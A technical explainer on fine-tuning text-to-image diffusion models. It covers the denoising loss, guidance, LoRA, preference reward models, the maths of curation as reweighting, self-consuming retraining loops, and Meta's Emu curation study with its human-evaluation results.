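# Fine-tuning pre-trained diffusion models on curated data with alignment objectives

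## How diffusion models are trained, steered and scored

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing that noise step by step. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, Flux and DALL-E 3, a user types a description, called the prompt, and the model turns noise into an image to match it. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. Because these images vary widely, the base model can produce striking, dull or harmful images. It also often misses details of the prompt.

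Developers fine-tune the base model by training it further. They may use a small set of images that people or scoring programs have picked for quality (a curated dataset), a record of people's choices between pairs of images, or an automatic score that stands in for those choices. Many add an alignment term, which is any weight, penalty or extra loss that pushes the model towards a stated preference or rule.

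### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out the standard training recipe in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It starts by ruining images on purpose. Over 1,000 steps, a fixed schedule adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image $x_0$ at each step, with a variance that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, until almost nothing of the image remains. Because many small Gaussian additions amount to one large one, the training program can jump straight to any step $t$:

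$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of random numbers of the same shape as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and noise:

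$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose the program randomly picks a photograph and the step number 250. With this schedule, the noisy version is about 0.72 times the photograph plus 0.69 times the noise. A pixel with brightness 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a noise value of −1.0 becomes 0.36 − 0.69 = −0.33. The network receives all the noisy pixel values and the step number. If it predicts a noise value of −0.8 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.04. The program adds up the errors over all pixels, calculates how each weight in the network contributed, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total. It then repeats the process many thousands of times, each time with another image, another step number and fresh noise.

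Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise at step 1,000, with no input image. It has the network predict the noise, subtracts a small scaled part of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise and moves on to step 999. It repeats this until the last step, which leaves a finished image.

This loss does not measure how beautiful or decent an image is, or how well it matches the prompt. A blurred snapshot in the training data counts as much as a fine portrait, and a network that minimises the loss learns to reproduce the mixture. A developer who wants different outputs can change either the training images or the loss itself.

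The denoising loss is also loosely related to the probability that the model will produce a given image. Ho and colleagues derived the loss from a bound on that probability, then dropped the bound's weighting of the different steps because doing so produced better images. On CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs, the change cut the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A diffusion model trained this way gives no exact probability for a finished image, so fine-tuning methods that need one have to approximate it.

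Flow matching, the variant behind Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). The network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$, instead of the noise, and a sampler follows the predicted velocities from noise back to an image. Researchers often call flow-matching models "diffusion models" too, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does for convenience.

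### Latent space and prompts

In 2021, the strongest diffusion models that worked directly on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days to train on a single high-end graphics card, and most of that computation went into detail too fine for people to notice. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation by first training a separate compressor. Its encoder shrinks the image to a smaller array, the latent, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the latent. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. A program that scores finished images needs the decoder's output, so training against its score takes extra computation.

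The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. Rombach and colleagues connected it to the denoising network by cross-attention: each location in the latent computes a weight for every element of the encoded prompt and takes in the weighted mix. The loss stays the same except that the noise prediction now depends on the prompt $y$ as well:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

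where $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $\tau$ the text encoder. Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder together with the rest, whereas Esser and colleagues used ready-made encoders for Stable Diffusion 3 and kept them frozen. A frozen encoder limits what later training can repair. If it gives two different prompts nearly the same numbers, the denoising network has little to tell them apart by.

### Classifier-free guidance

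A model trained in this way follows its prompt only loosely. Nearly every text-to-image system strengthens the effect at generation time with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program blanks out the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in text-to-image models) at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. Blanking it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse. During generation the program runs the network twice at every step and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

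$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $c$ is the condition and $w$ the guidance strength. If the network predicts 0.3 for some element with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a strength of 3 gives 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, well above both predictions. Many texts, including *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), write the same rule with a scale $s = 1 + w$. Setting $s = 0$ ignores the prompt, $s = 1$ gives the conditional prediction, and $s > 1$ moves the result beyond the conditional prediction, further from the prompt-free one.

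Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. On small pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Ho and Salimans raised $w$ from 0 to 4, and the Inception score rose from 54 to 260. That score rises when a classifier can recognise each picture with confidence. Over the same range, FID improved briefly at $w = 0.1$ but then worsened, going from 1.8 to 26.2 overall, because the strongly guided pictures no longer covered the full range of the real ones. Their colours were also oversaturated. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some groups are already rare in the data.

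Guidance changes a model's images without retraining, so two models with identical weights will differ in fidelity and variety if they are run at different guidance strengths. A fair test of fine-tuning therefore has to use the same strength for both models or search for the best strength for each.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. It leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first, and it needs memory for the training state of every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common economy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a small addition to it:

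$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ is 1,000 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,000, so only 8,000 numbers are trained. $B$ starts at zero, so the tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, the developer can merge $BA$ into the original weights, so that the tuned model runs no slower than the base model, and can later subtract it to recover the base model.

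Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the file stored for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Those figures don't apply to image models, which are much smaller, but the algebra works for any weight matrix. Developers who tune diffusion models towards a reward typically use LoRA, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

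### Turning human choices into a score

People cannot rate every image a model makes during training, so developers train a reward model, a network that scores an image, usually together with its prompt. The training material is mostly comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two pictures they prefer than to put a number on one. The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to scores. It gives the probability that a person prefers image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ for prompt $c$ as

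$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,\,x^w)\, -\, r(c,\,x^l))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To train the network, the program takes a pair of images that a person has judged, computes the probability that the current scores assign to the person's choice, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If the chosen image already scores higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores lower by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the update shifts the two scores more strongly in favor of the chosen image. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives this as the standard loss for reward models. A similar loss can train the diffusion model directly on pairs.

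The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its result, and a score of 0.26 from one reward model can't be compared with 10.5 from another. It also gives each image a single score for everyone, which averages the preferences of people who disagree.

### The standard reward models

Five scorers recur in papers on tuning image models. The oldest and simplest is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, the non-profit group that assembled the largest open collections of web images. It is a small network on top of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. LAION trained the predictor on ratings people gave to individual images. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score doesn't depend on whether the image matches the prompt.

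PickScore is based on choices made by volunteers. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), by Kirstain and colleagues, describes a web app in which users write their own prompts and choose between two images generated for each one. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) notes that the app also accepted ties and recorded which user made each choice, so that researchers can study individual tastes.

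For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional firm and gave them written guidelines. For each prompt from a real user, the annotators rated four to nine images on faithfulness, visual quality and harmlessness, then ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs.

The Human Preference Score, now in its third version, also relies on recruited annotators. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue that the data behind HPSv2 stopped at generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.0 era and lacked good real photographs, so the scorer had no examples of the best images. They added images from newer generators, high-quality photographs, and choices that Midjourney users had made on its Discord server. Their network outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single number, so that it can represent uncertainty when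 two images are close in quality.

| Scorer | Built on | Human judgements in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Marks for single images, without prompts |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 584,000 pairs, judged by app users |
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text network | 136,892 pairs, from paid annotators' rankings |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | About 798,000 pairs, judged by annotators |
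| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million pairs, from annotators and Midjourney users |

All of these scores are rough. On test pairs from their own annotation project, which favours their own model, Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the image people preferred 65% of the time. The aesthetic predictor scored 57% and plain CLIP similarity 55%, where chance would give 50%. But two annotators also agreed with each other only 65% of the time, so much of the remaining error comes from the judgements themselves, and a better network would not remove it. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for their new data, against 59.9% for the HPSv2 data, partly because they required annotators to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. Of the annotated pairs, the training set kept only those on which the judges were nearly unanimous, so a scorer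 trained on them gets few examples of pictures that people disagree about.

### Four meanings of alignment

Papers on tuning diffusion models use "alignment" for at least four different aims.

- *Visual appeal*: people find the picture attractive and free of flaws such as distorted limbs.
- *Faithfulness to the prompt*: the picture contains the right objects, in the right number, with the right colours and positions.
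- *Safety*: the model does not produce violent, sexual, illegal or otherwise harmful images.
- *Fair representation*: across many pictures, the model does not show doctors only as men or beautiful people only as white.

Surveys tend to group toxicity and bias together. Xu and colleagues list "toxicity and biases" as one problem, and Wu, Si and colleagues (2025) refer to "toxic or biased content" in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*. But the two need different measurements. A judge can identify toxicity in a single image, whereas bias shows only in proportions over many images, such as the share of doctors depicted as men. A reward model that scores one image at a time therefore cannot measure bias.

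The aims can also conflict. For a prompt that asks for gore, a more faithful picture is less safe. A picture can also be appealing without being faithful, and the aesthetic predictor could still score it highly because it ignores the prompt. In a small test by Xu and colleagues, members of the research team ranked the pictures that six image generators made from 100 real prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked fourth with these judges but first by average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. CLIP measures faithfulness imperfectly, so its own error may explain some of the gap, but a developer who had tuned for CLIP similarity would have been optimizing for something other than what these judges liked. A general preference score doesn't solve this problem, because it combines appeal, faithfulness and sometimes harmlessness into one number, and a rise in that number doesn't show which of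 them improved.

### The usual order of training

Developers first pre-train a diffusion model on web-scale data with the denoising loss. They then continue training with the same loss on a curated dataset, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The last stage is preference or reward training, in which they use pairs of images or a reward model to adjust what the model already produces. Wu and colleagues describe this sequence as typical for diffusion models, and Liu and colleagues trace it to language models, where developers had already shown that it works.

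In the last stage, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and add a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. They add the penalty because reward models are reliable only on images similar to those they were trained on.

Not every developer goes through all three stages. Liu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3's developers applied Diffusion-DPO, a preference-training method that learns from pairs, to its large base models.

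## What selecting data does to a model's output distribution

Curating images for fine-tuning makes some kinds of image more common in the training data and others rarer. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the ordinary denoising loss, so the model can learn the curators' taste only from these changed frequencies. A short calculation gives the output distribution that perfect training would produce, though real training falls short of it, sometimes by a lot.

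### Selection as reweighting

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ in the pool that the curators look through, and let $a(x)$ be the chance that they accept it. The accepted images follow the distribution

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,a(x')}$$

The denominator is the average acceptance rate. Dividing by it, which is called renormalising, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. An image gains probability if curators accept it more often than average and loses probability if they accept it less often.

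Suppose 70% of a base model's images are ordinary, 25% are polished and 5% are stark, such as a bare wall in flat light. Curators accept 1% of the ordinary images, 10% of the polished ones and 0.5% of the stark ones. From 100,000 images, they keep 700 ordinary, 2,500 polished and 25 stark. If a model learns to reproduce these proportions exactly, and the curators then select from its output at the same rates, the shares change as follows.

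| | Ordinary | Polished | Stark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| After one round | 21.7% | 77.5% | 0.8% |
| After two rounds | 2.7% | 97.2% | 0.05% |
| First round's result mixed half and half with the original data | 45.9% | 51.3% | 2.9% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of polished to ordinary images by ten. The curators accept stark images half as often as ordinary ones. In the first round, the average acceptance rate is 3.2%, more than six times the rate for stark images, so their share falls to less than a sixth of its initial value.

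Selection can make a rare image common, but it can't add an image that the pool lacks. If curators choose from professional photographs instead of the base model's output, $p$ is the distribution of those photographs, and a perfectly trained model would also lack whatever they lack. For a text-to-image model, the calculation applies to each prompt separately. A prompt with no accepted images has no target distribution, and the tuned model's response to it depends on what the network carries over from other prompts.

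The same arithmetic applies when selection also weights the examples it keeps. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, describes fine-tuning that weights each example with a positive reward in proportion to that reward and drops the rest. The loss then measures the mismatch between the model and the reweighted data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which every kept example has the same weight.

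### The same target from a reward and a KL penalty

Preference and reward training start from a different formula. The developer has a reward $r(x)$ and a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and looks for the output distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

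The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. To solve the problem, define a candidate distribution $q^*$ and its normalising constant $Z$:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Since $r(x) = \beta\log\left(Z\,q^*(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$, substituting for $r$ turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

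The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique solution. For models that take prompts, Ouyang and colleagues give the same formula with a separate constant $Z$ for each prompt. The solution stays close to the reference model when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the images with the highest reward when $\beta$ is small.

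Selection gives exactly this solution when the pool is the reference and the acceptance rate $a(x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The acceptance rate therefore implies a reward, $r(x) = \beta \log a(x)$ plus any constant, even if the curators never wrote one down. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the reward for a polished image is 2.3 higher than for an ordinary one, and the reward for a stark image is 0.7 lower. Selecting twice at the same rates squares the acceptance rates, which is equivalent to halving $\beta$. A rule that always rejects some kind of image implies a reward of minus infinity for it.

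Mixing in original data also restrains the model, but does so by setting a minimum share for each kind of image. If half of the training data always comes from the original distribution, stark images can't fall below 2.5% of the output in the ideal case, however rarely the curators choose them. A KL penalty sets no minimum, so with a small enough $\beta$ their share can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

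A diffusion model has to reach the new distribution by way of noisy images. Its noise prediction is, up to sign and scale, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image $x_t$, which is the direction in which that image becomes more probable. Ouyang and colleagues show that the ideal tuned model adds one correction to the base model's gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t, c\right]$$

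Here $x_0$ is the finished image and $c$ is the prompt. For selection, the expectation is proportional to the probability that curators will accept the finished image, given the noisy one. The correction therefore pushes each noisy image towards versions that are more likely to be accepted once finished. Supervised fine-tuning has to teach the network this correction at every noise level, using only the accepted images. Reward training can also use rejected images, but whether its KL penalty keeps the model near the reference in practice is an empirical question.

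### Retraining on chosen outputs

Image services can repeat this selection with each new model. Midjourney offers users four versions of a picture, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones they chose to enlarge. If developers train the next model on such pictures, users then choose among that model's outputs, and those choices can be used to train another. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit of this process.

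In their model, a user sees $K$ images drawn from the current model and picks image $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two images to $K$. The next model trains on the picked images alone. With four images to choose from, no image's probability can grow more than fourfold in a round, so a small $K$ slows the change. As $K$ grows, each round approaches the exact reweighting by $e^{r(x)}$. In that limit, $t$ rounds give the same distribution as solving the KL-regularised objective once with $\beta = 1/t$.

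The theorem assumes that the reward is fixed and has an upper limit, that the first model gives positive probability to images that reach this limit, and that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of picked images. Under these conditions, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to the top-scoring images and renormalised, so those images keep their original relative proportions and the probability of every other image goes to zero. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r(x)}$, which goes to zero as the loop converges. In the worked example, the loop would end with only polished images.

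Mixing in original data changes the outcome. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ then stays above its starting level in every round. They also showed that the model stays within a fixed KL distance of the original distribution if the original data's share of the training set exceeds $(K-1)/K$, which is three quarters when users choose among four images. They did not prove that the mixed loop settles down. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, supplied that proof under the same condition on the share. For very large $K$ they found that any positive share $\alpha$ of original data is enough, provided the original distribution includes some top-scoring images, and they gave the limit as a formula:

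$$p_*(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{\alpha}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,Q(x)/c}$$

$Q(x)$ corresponds to the acceptance rate, and $c$ is its average once the loop has settled. If half of the training data in the worked example is original in every round, the formula gives 38.0% ordinary, 59.4% polished and 2.6% stark. The first mixed round is already close, at 45.9%, 51.3% and 2.9%, so most of the change happens at the start. Zhao and colleagues also proved that without original data the end point is unstable, because a tiny change in the rewards can change it completely. For example, if curators accept one kind of image 10% of the time and another 10.1% of the time, the second kind eventually takes over.

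Experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, agree qualitatively with the theory. In each round, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 images with a flow-matching model and kept 2,500 for retraining. When they rewarded images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, regardless of the class it recognised. The proportions of the classes still drifted apart, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A developer who filters images by a general quality score could unintentionally shift the mix of subjects in the same way. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off.

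### When tastes differ or change

Ferbach's theorem applies to a single fixed preference. Zhao and colleagues allow raters to disagree but model the disagreement as random variation in how each image is valued. With a large pool, this variation averages out to one acceptance rate per image, and the loop still collapses onto the images with the highest rate.

The result changes if each group of raters fills its own part of the training set. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed a retraining loop in which each selection follows one of two rewards, picked at random with fixed probabilities. If the rewards favour clearly different images, the model keeps both kinds, in shares close to those probabilities, without any real data. In the worked example, suppose a second group of curators supplies half of each round's training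 set and accepts 10% of stark images, 1% of ordinary ones and 0.5% of polished ones. With repeated retraining, the output becomes half polished and half stark, and the ordinary images disappear because they are neither group's first choice, although they were 70% of the original output.

Falahati and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with rewards for particular classes. They measured the entropy of the class proportions, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. One reward gave an entropy of 0.03, two balanced rewards gave 1.10 and five gave 1.69. This is weak evidence that varied preferences preserve diversity in general, because each added reward directly favored another class. The runs with unequally weighted rewards are more informative. When one of two rewards governed 30% of the choices, the entropy was only 0.04, whereas a 30/70 split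 between two classes would give 0.61, so the reward with less weight had almost no visible effect on the output. The theory could explain this if the two rewards overlapped, but imperfect training could also be the cause.

Users' tastes may also drift towards what the model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, proved that, without real data, any kind of image with a large enough early lead in both the output and the users' taste will take over. In their CIFAR-10 runs, a simulated taste for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and a taste for cats shifted the output towards cats. The simulated taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so these runs mostly show selection by a nearly fixed taste, although Wei and colleagues report the same result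 at other speeds.

With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal under either taste. The choice of real images mattered too. When half of the training data was real and spread evenly over the classes, the four classes that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect ended at 5.9% to 7.7% of the output. When a third was real and weighted towards the protected classes, they ended at 8.4% to 11.3%.

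Some people may choose carelessly, or against other users' interests. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, showed that users' expected reward still rises if these choices are positively correlated with what users want. If the correlation is negative, the reward is no longer guaranteed to rise, even when real data is added. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner filters the output before the public does, and finds that whoever chooses first gains lasting influence.

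Even well-chosen data can backfire when models train on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives a simplified example with a caption model and an image model. The curated captions would by themselves raise the caption model's reward, but the image model changes in response, and its effect on the shared data reverses the gain. Web-scale training sets already contain images from many generators, so a developer can't assume that a training loop involves only one model.

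### From the ideal target to a few thousand images

The reweighting results assume that the model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. A real curated set may hold only about 2,000 images, like the one used for Meta's image generator Emu. After one round of selection in the worked example, a random set of that size would contain about 16 stark images, though chance could easily make it 10 or 22. After two rounds, it would contain one on average, and 38% of such sets would contain none. These few images also have to cover every subject, so they are too few to determine how often a stark picture should appear for the prompt "a dog", let alone "a dog in a kitchen at night".

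The denoising loss doesn't fill these gaps in a useful way. For a finite set of training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the prediction that minimises the loss amounts to guessing that the clean image is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Near the end of generation little noise remains, and the closest training image gets almost all the weight. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore output only copies of the curated images. To reach the theorems' ideal, a smooth distribution over new images that curators would have accepted, the network must not minimise the loss fully.

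Which new images count as similar to the curated ones must then depend on something other than the data. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, define similarity explicitly. They place a small Gaussian bump on each reference image, so that nearby images also receive some probability. Narrow bumps give near-copies, while wide ones blur distinctions between images. For pictures, they measure distance in the internal representation of a pre-trained network, because pixel distances often don't match what people see as similar. In ordinary fine-tuning, similarity is implicit in what the base model has already learned, which largely determines whether training on a polished photograph of a dog also makes the model's images of cats, or its drawings of dogs, more polished.

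Supervised fine-tuning on a curated set has no KL penalty, so the optimiser settings and the stopping point affect how far the model moves from the base model. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on language-model agents, notes that when fine-tuning on filtered data, only the number of training rounds limits this movement. If the developer stops early, the model stays close to the base model and learns only part of the curators' preferences. Training for longer brings it closer to copying the curated images. LoRA and a low learning rate also restrict how far the weights can move. None of these settings appears in the reweighting formula, so two developers with the same 2,000 images can end up with quite different models.

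Tuned models can fail to match the target distribution even when researchers know it exactly. Lee and colleagues tested this on eight clusters of points in a plane, with a reward that favoured some regions. A reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty and Adjoint Matching, which treats tuning as a control problem, both produced distributions further from the correct one than Lee's method did. Both did much worse when the model generated its output in only a few steps.

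The CIFAR-10 experiments used finite training sets, and selection still moved the output in the predicted direction. But they mainly tracked the shares of ten broad classes, which can be estimated from a few thousand images. Variety within a class is harder to preserve. A good classifier is nearly certain about most airplanes, so reweighting by its airplane score should leave most of the variety among airplanes intact. In Falahati's experiments, however, variance within classes was 0.05 after retraining with a single preference, against 0.72 with two balanced ones. Nearly empty classes may have pulled down the 0.05 average, but it is consistent with the model losing more variety than selection alone would remove.

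## Supervised fine-tuning on a small curated set

The practice of fine-tuning an image generator on a few thousand hand-picked images goes back to Meta's Emu. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) first trained a latent diffusion model with 2.8 billion weights on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on only 2,000. Other developers soon added a similar stage, but according to *Alchemist* (Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2025), they kept their data private and often described it in too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. Yandex, the Russian technology company behind *Alchemist*, released an open set of 3,350 images and tested it on five base models, so the drawbacks of fine-tuning on it are easier to see than with Emu's set.

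### From billions of images to 2,000

Dai and colleagues began with billions of images. Automatic filters removed images that were offensive, had low aesthetic scores, had a lot of overlaid text, or matched their captions poorly according to CLIP, which left a few hundred million. The team then filtered by size and shape, used a classifier to balance subjects such as portraits, food, animals, landscapes and cars, and applied Meta's proprietary quality signals, such as the number of likes. About 200,000 images remained.

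People did the last two rounds of filtering. Trained generalists first reduced the set from 200,000 images to 20,000. They aimed to remove low- and medium-quality images without losing any excellent ones, so some mediocre images could remain. Specialists who knew the principles of photography then selected the best 2,000, and in this round the team preferred losing a good image to keeping a doubtful one.

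The specialists' guideline for photorealistic images covered composition, lighting, colour, and the relation between subject and background. It listed angled light, vibrant colours, strong contrast and a sense of depth as desirable, and monochrome pictures, lacklustre light, and cluttered or overly plain backgrounds as undesirable. It also included questions of taste about whether the picture told a compelling story, whether the photographer could have taken it significantly better, and whether it was among the best photos the specialist had ever seen of the subject.

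Under these rules, the acceptance rate in the reweighting formula is close to zero for stark images. A bare wall in flat light, for example, fails the criteria for light, colour and background. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are subjective and depend on culture, and they expect the method to work for other tastes too.

### Stopping while the loss still falls

The team fine-tuned in batches of 64 images for at most 15,000 steps, or up to 960,000 training examples and 480 passes over the 2,000 images. They stopped while the denoising loss was still falling because longer training made the model overfit the set and begin to lose visual concepts.

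The loss can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it keeps falling as the network comes closer to copying the curated images. Dai and colleagues found their stopping point by trial and error. Startsev and colleagues used a more explicit criterion. They generated images for 128 validation prompts and, when possible, chose the training settings and stopping point that gave the most appealing and detailed images without a statistically significant decline in any other respect. Their final runs used a batch size of 80 and ranged from 5,000 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 40,000 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, or about 120 to 955 passes over the data.

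Neither team reports a search for near-copies of the training images among the outputs, which would be a natural check after hundreds of passes.

### What human judges saw in Emu

Dai and colleagues compared the tuned model with its base model on 1,600 PartiPrompts, a standard test set, and on 2,100 prompts modelled on what real users ask for. Five annotators per pair judged visual appeal by choosing the better picture without seeing the prompt. Three annotators judged faithfulness by choosing the picture that matched the prompt better, and could also answer "both" or "neither", which counted as a tie.

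| Question | Prompts | Tuned model preferred | Tie | Base model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | PartiPrompts | 82.9% | 1.7% | 15.4% |
| Visual appeal | User-style prompts | 91.2% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Faithfulness | PartiPrompts | 36.7% | 42.3% | 21.0% |
| Faithfulness | User-style prompts | 47.9% | 33.6% | 18.5% |

The gain in appeal is very large. The gain in faithfulness is smaller, with the tuned model winning 64% of the PartiPrompts pairs in which annotators saw a difference. Dai and colleagues conclude that tuning did not reduce the model's generality, meaning the range of subjects and styles it can draw, and their faithfulness test supports this. Neither that test nor any other they ran measures how much images for the same prompt differ from each other.

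They also tuned models on random subsets of different sizes, drawn from the 2,000 images, and compared the results with SDXL 1.0, a leading open model at the time, on visual appeal alone.

| Images used for tuning | Win rate against SDXL |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

The first 100 images brought 84% of the total improvement.

To explain this, Dai and colleagues hypothesize that a well-trained base model can already make beautiful images but isn't guided towards making them every time. Tuning would then restrict its output to a subset that shares the statistics of the curated pictures. The reweighting formula describes this kind of selection from the base model's own output.

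The size test fits the hypothesis well. A hundred pictures can't teach a network what the subjects of 1,600 varied prompts look like, so that knowledge must come from pre-training. Sketches and cartoons also improved, although the selection criteria came from photography. The hypothesis also implies, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, that the tuned model may still struggle with objects the base model never properly learned to draw.

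But this evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to draw, say, fifty images from the base model for each prompt, have people pick the best, and check whether the tuned model's ordinary output looks better. If it did, tuning would have taught the model something new. Dai and colleagues report no such comparison.

They also raised the noise offset from 0.02 to 0.1 during tuning. This setting adds a random shift to the training noise, which makes high-contrast pictures easier to generate, and they credit it with improving aesthetics in pre-training. So some of the jump from 24.8% to 60.3% may come from the offset rather than the hundred images. The further rise to 67.0% is easier to attribute to the data, if all three tuned models used the same offset.

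The effect also appears in other architectures. Dai and colleagues tuned a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and a masked transformer, which fills in an image piece by piece, on 2,000 images each. Both improved in appeal and faithfulness.

### Scoring images by a diffusion model's attention

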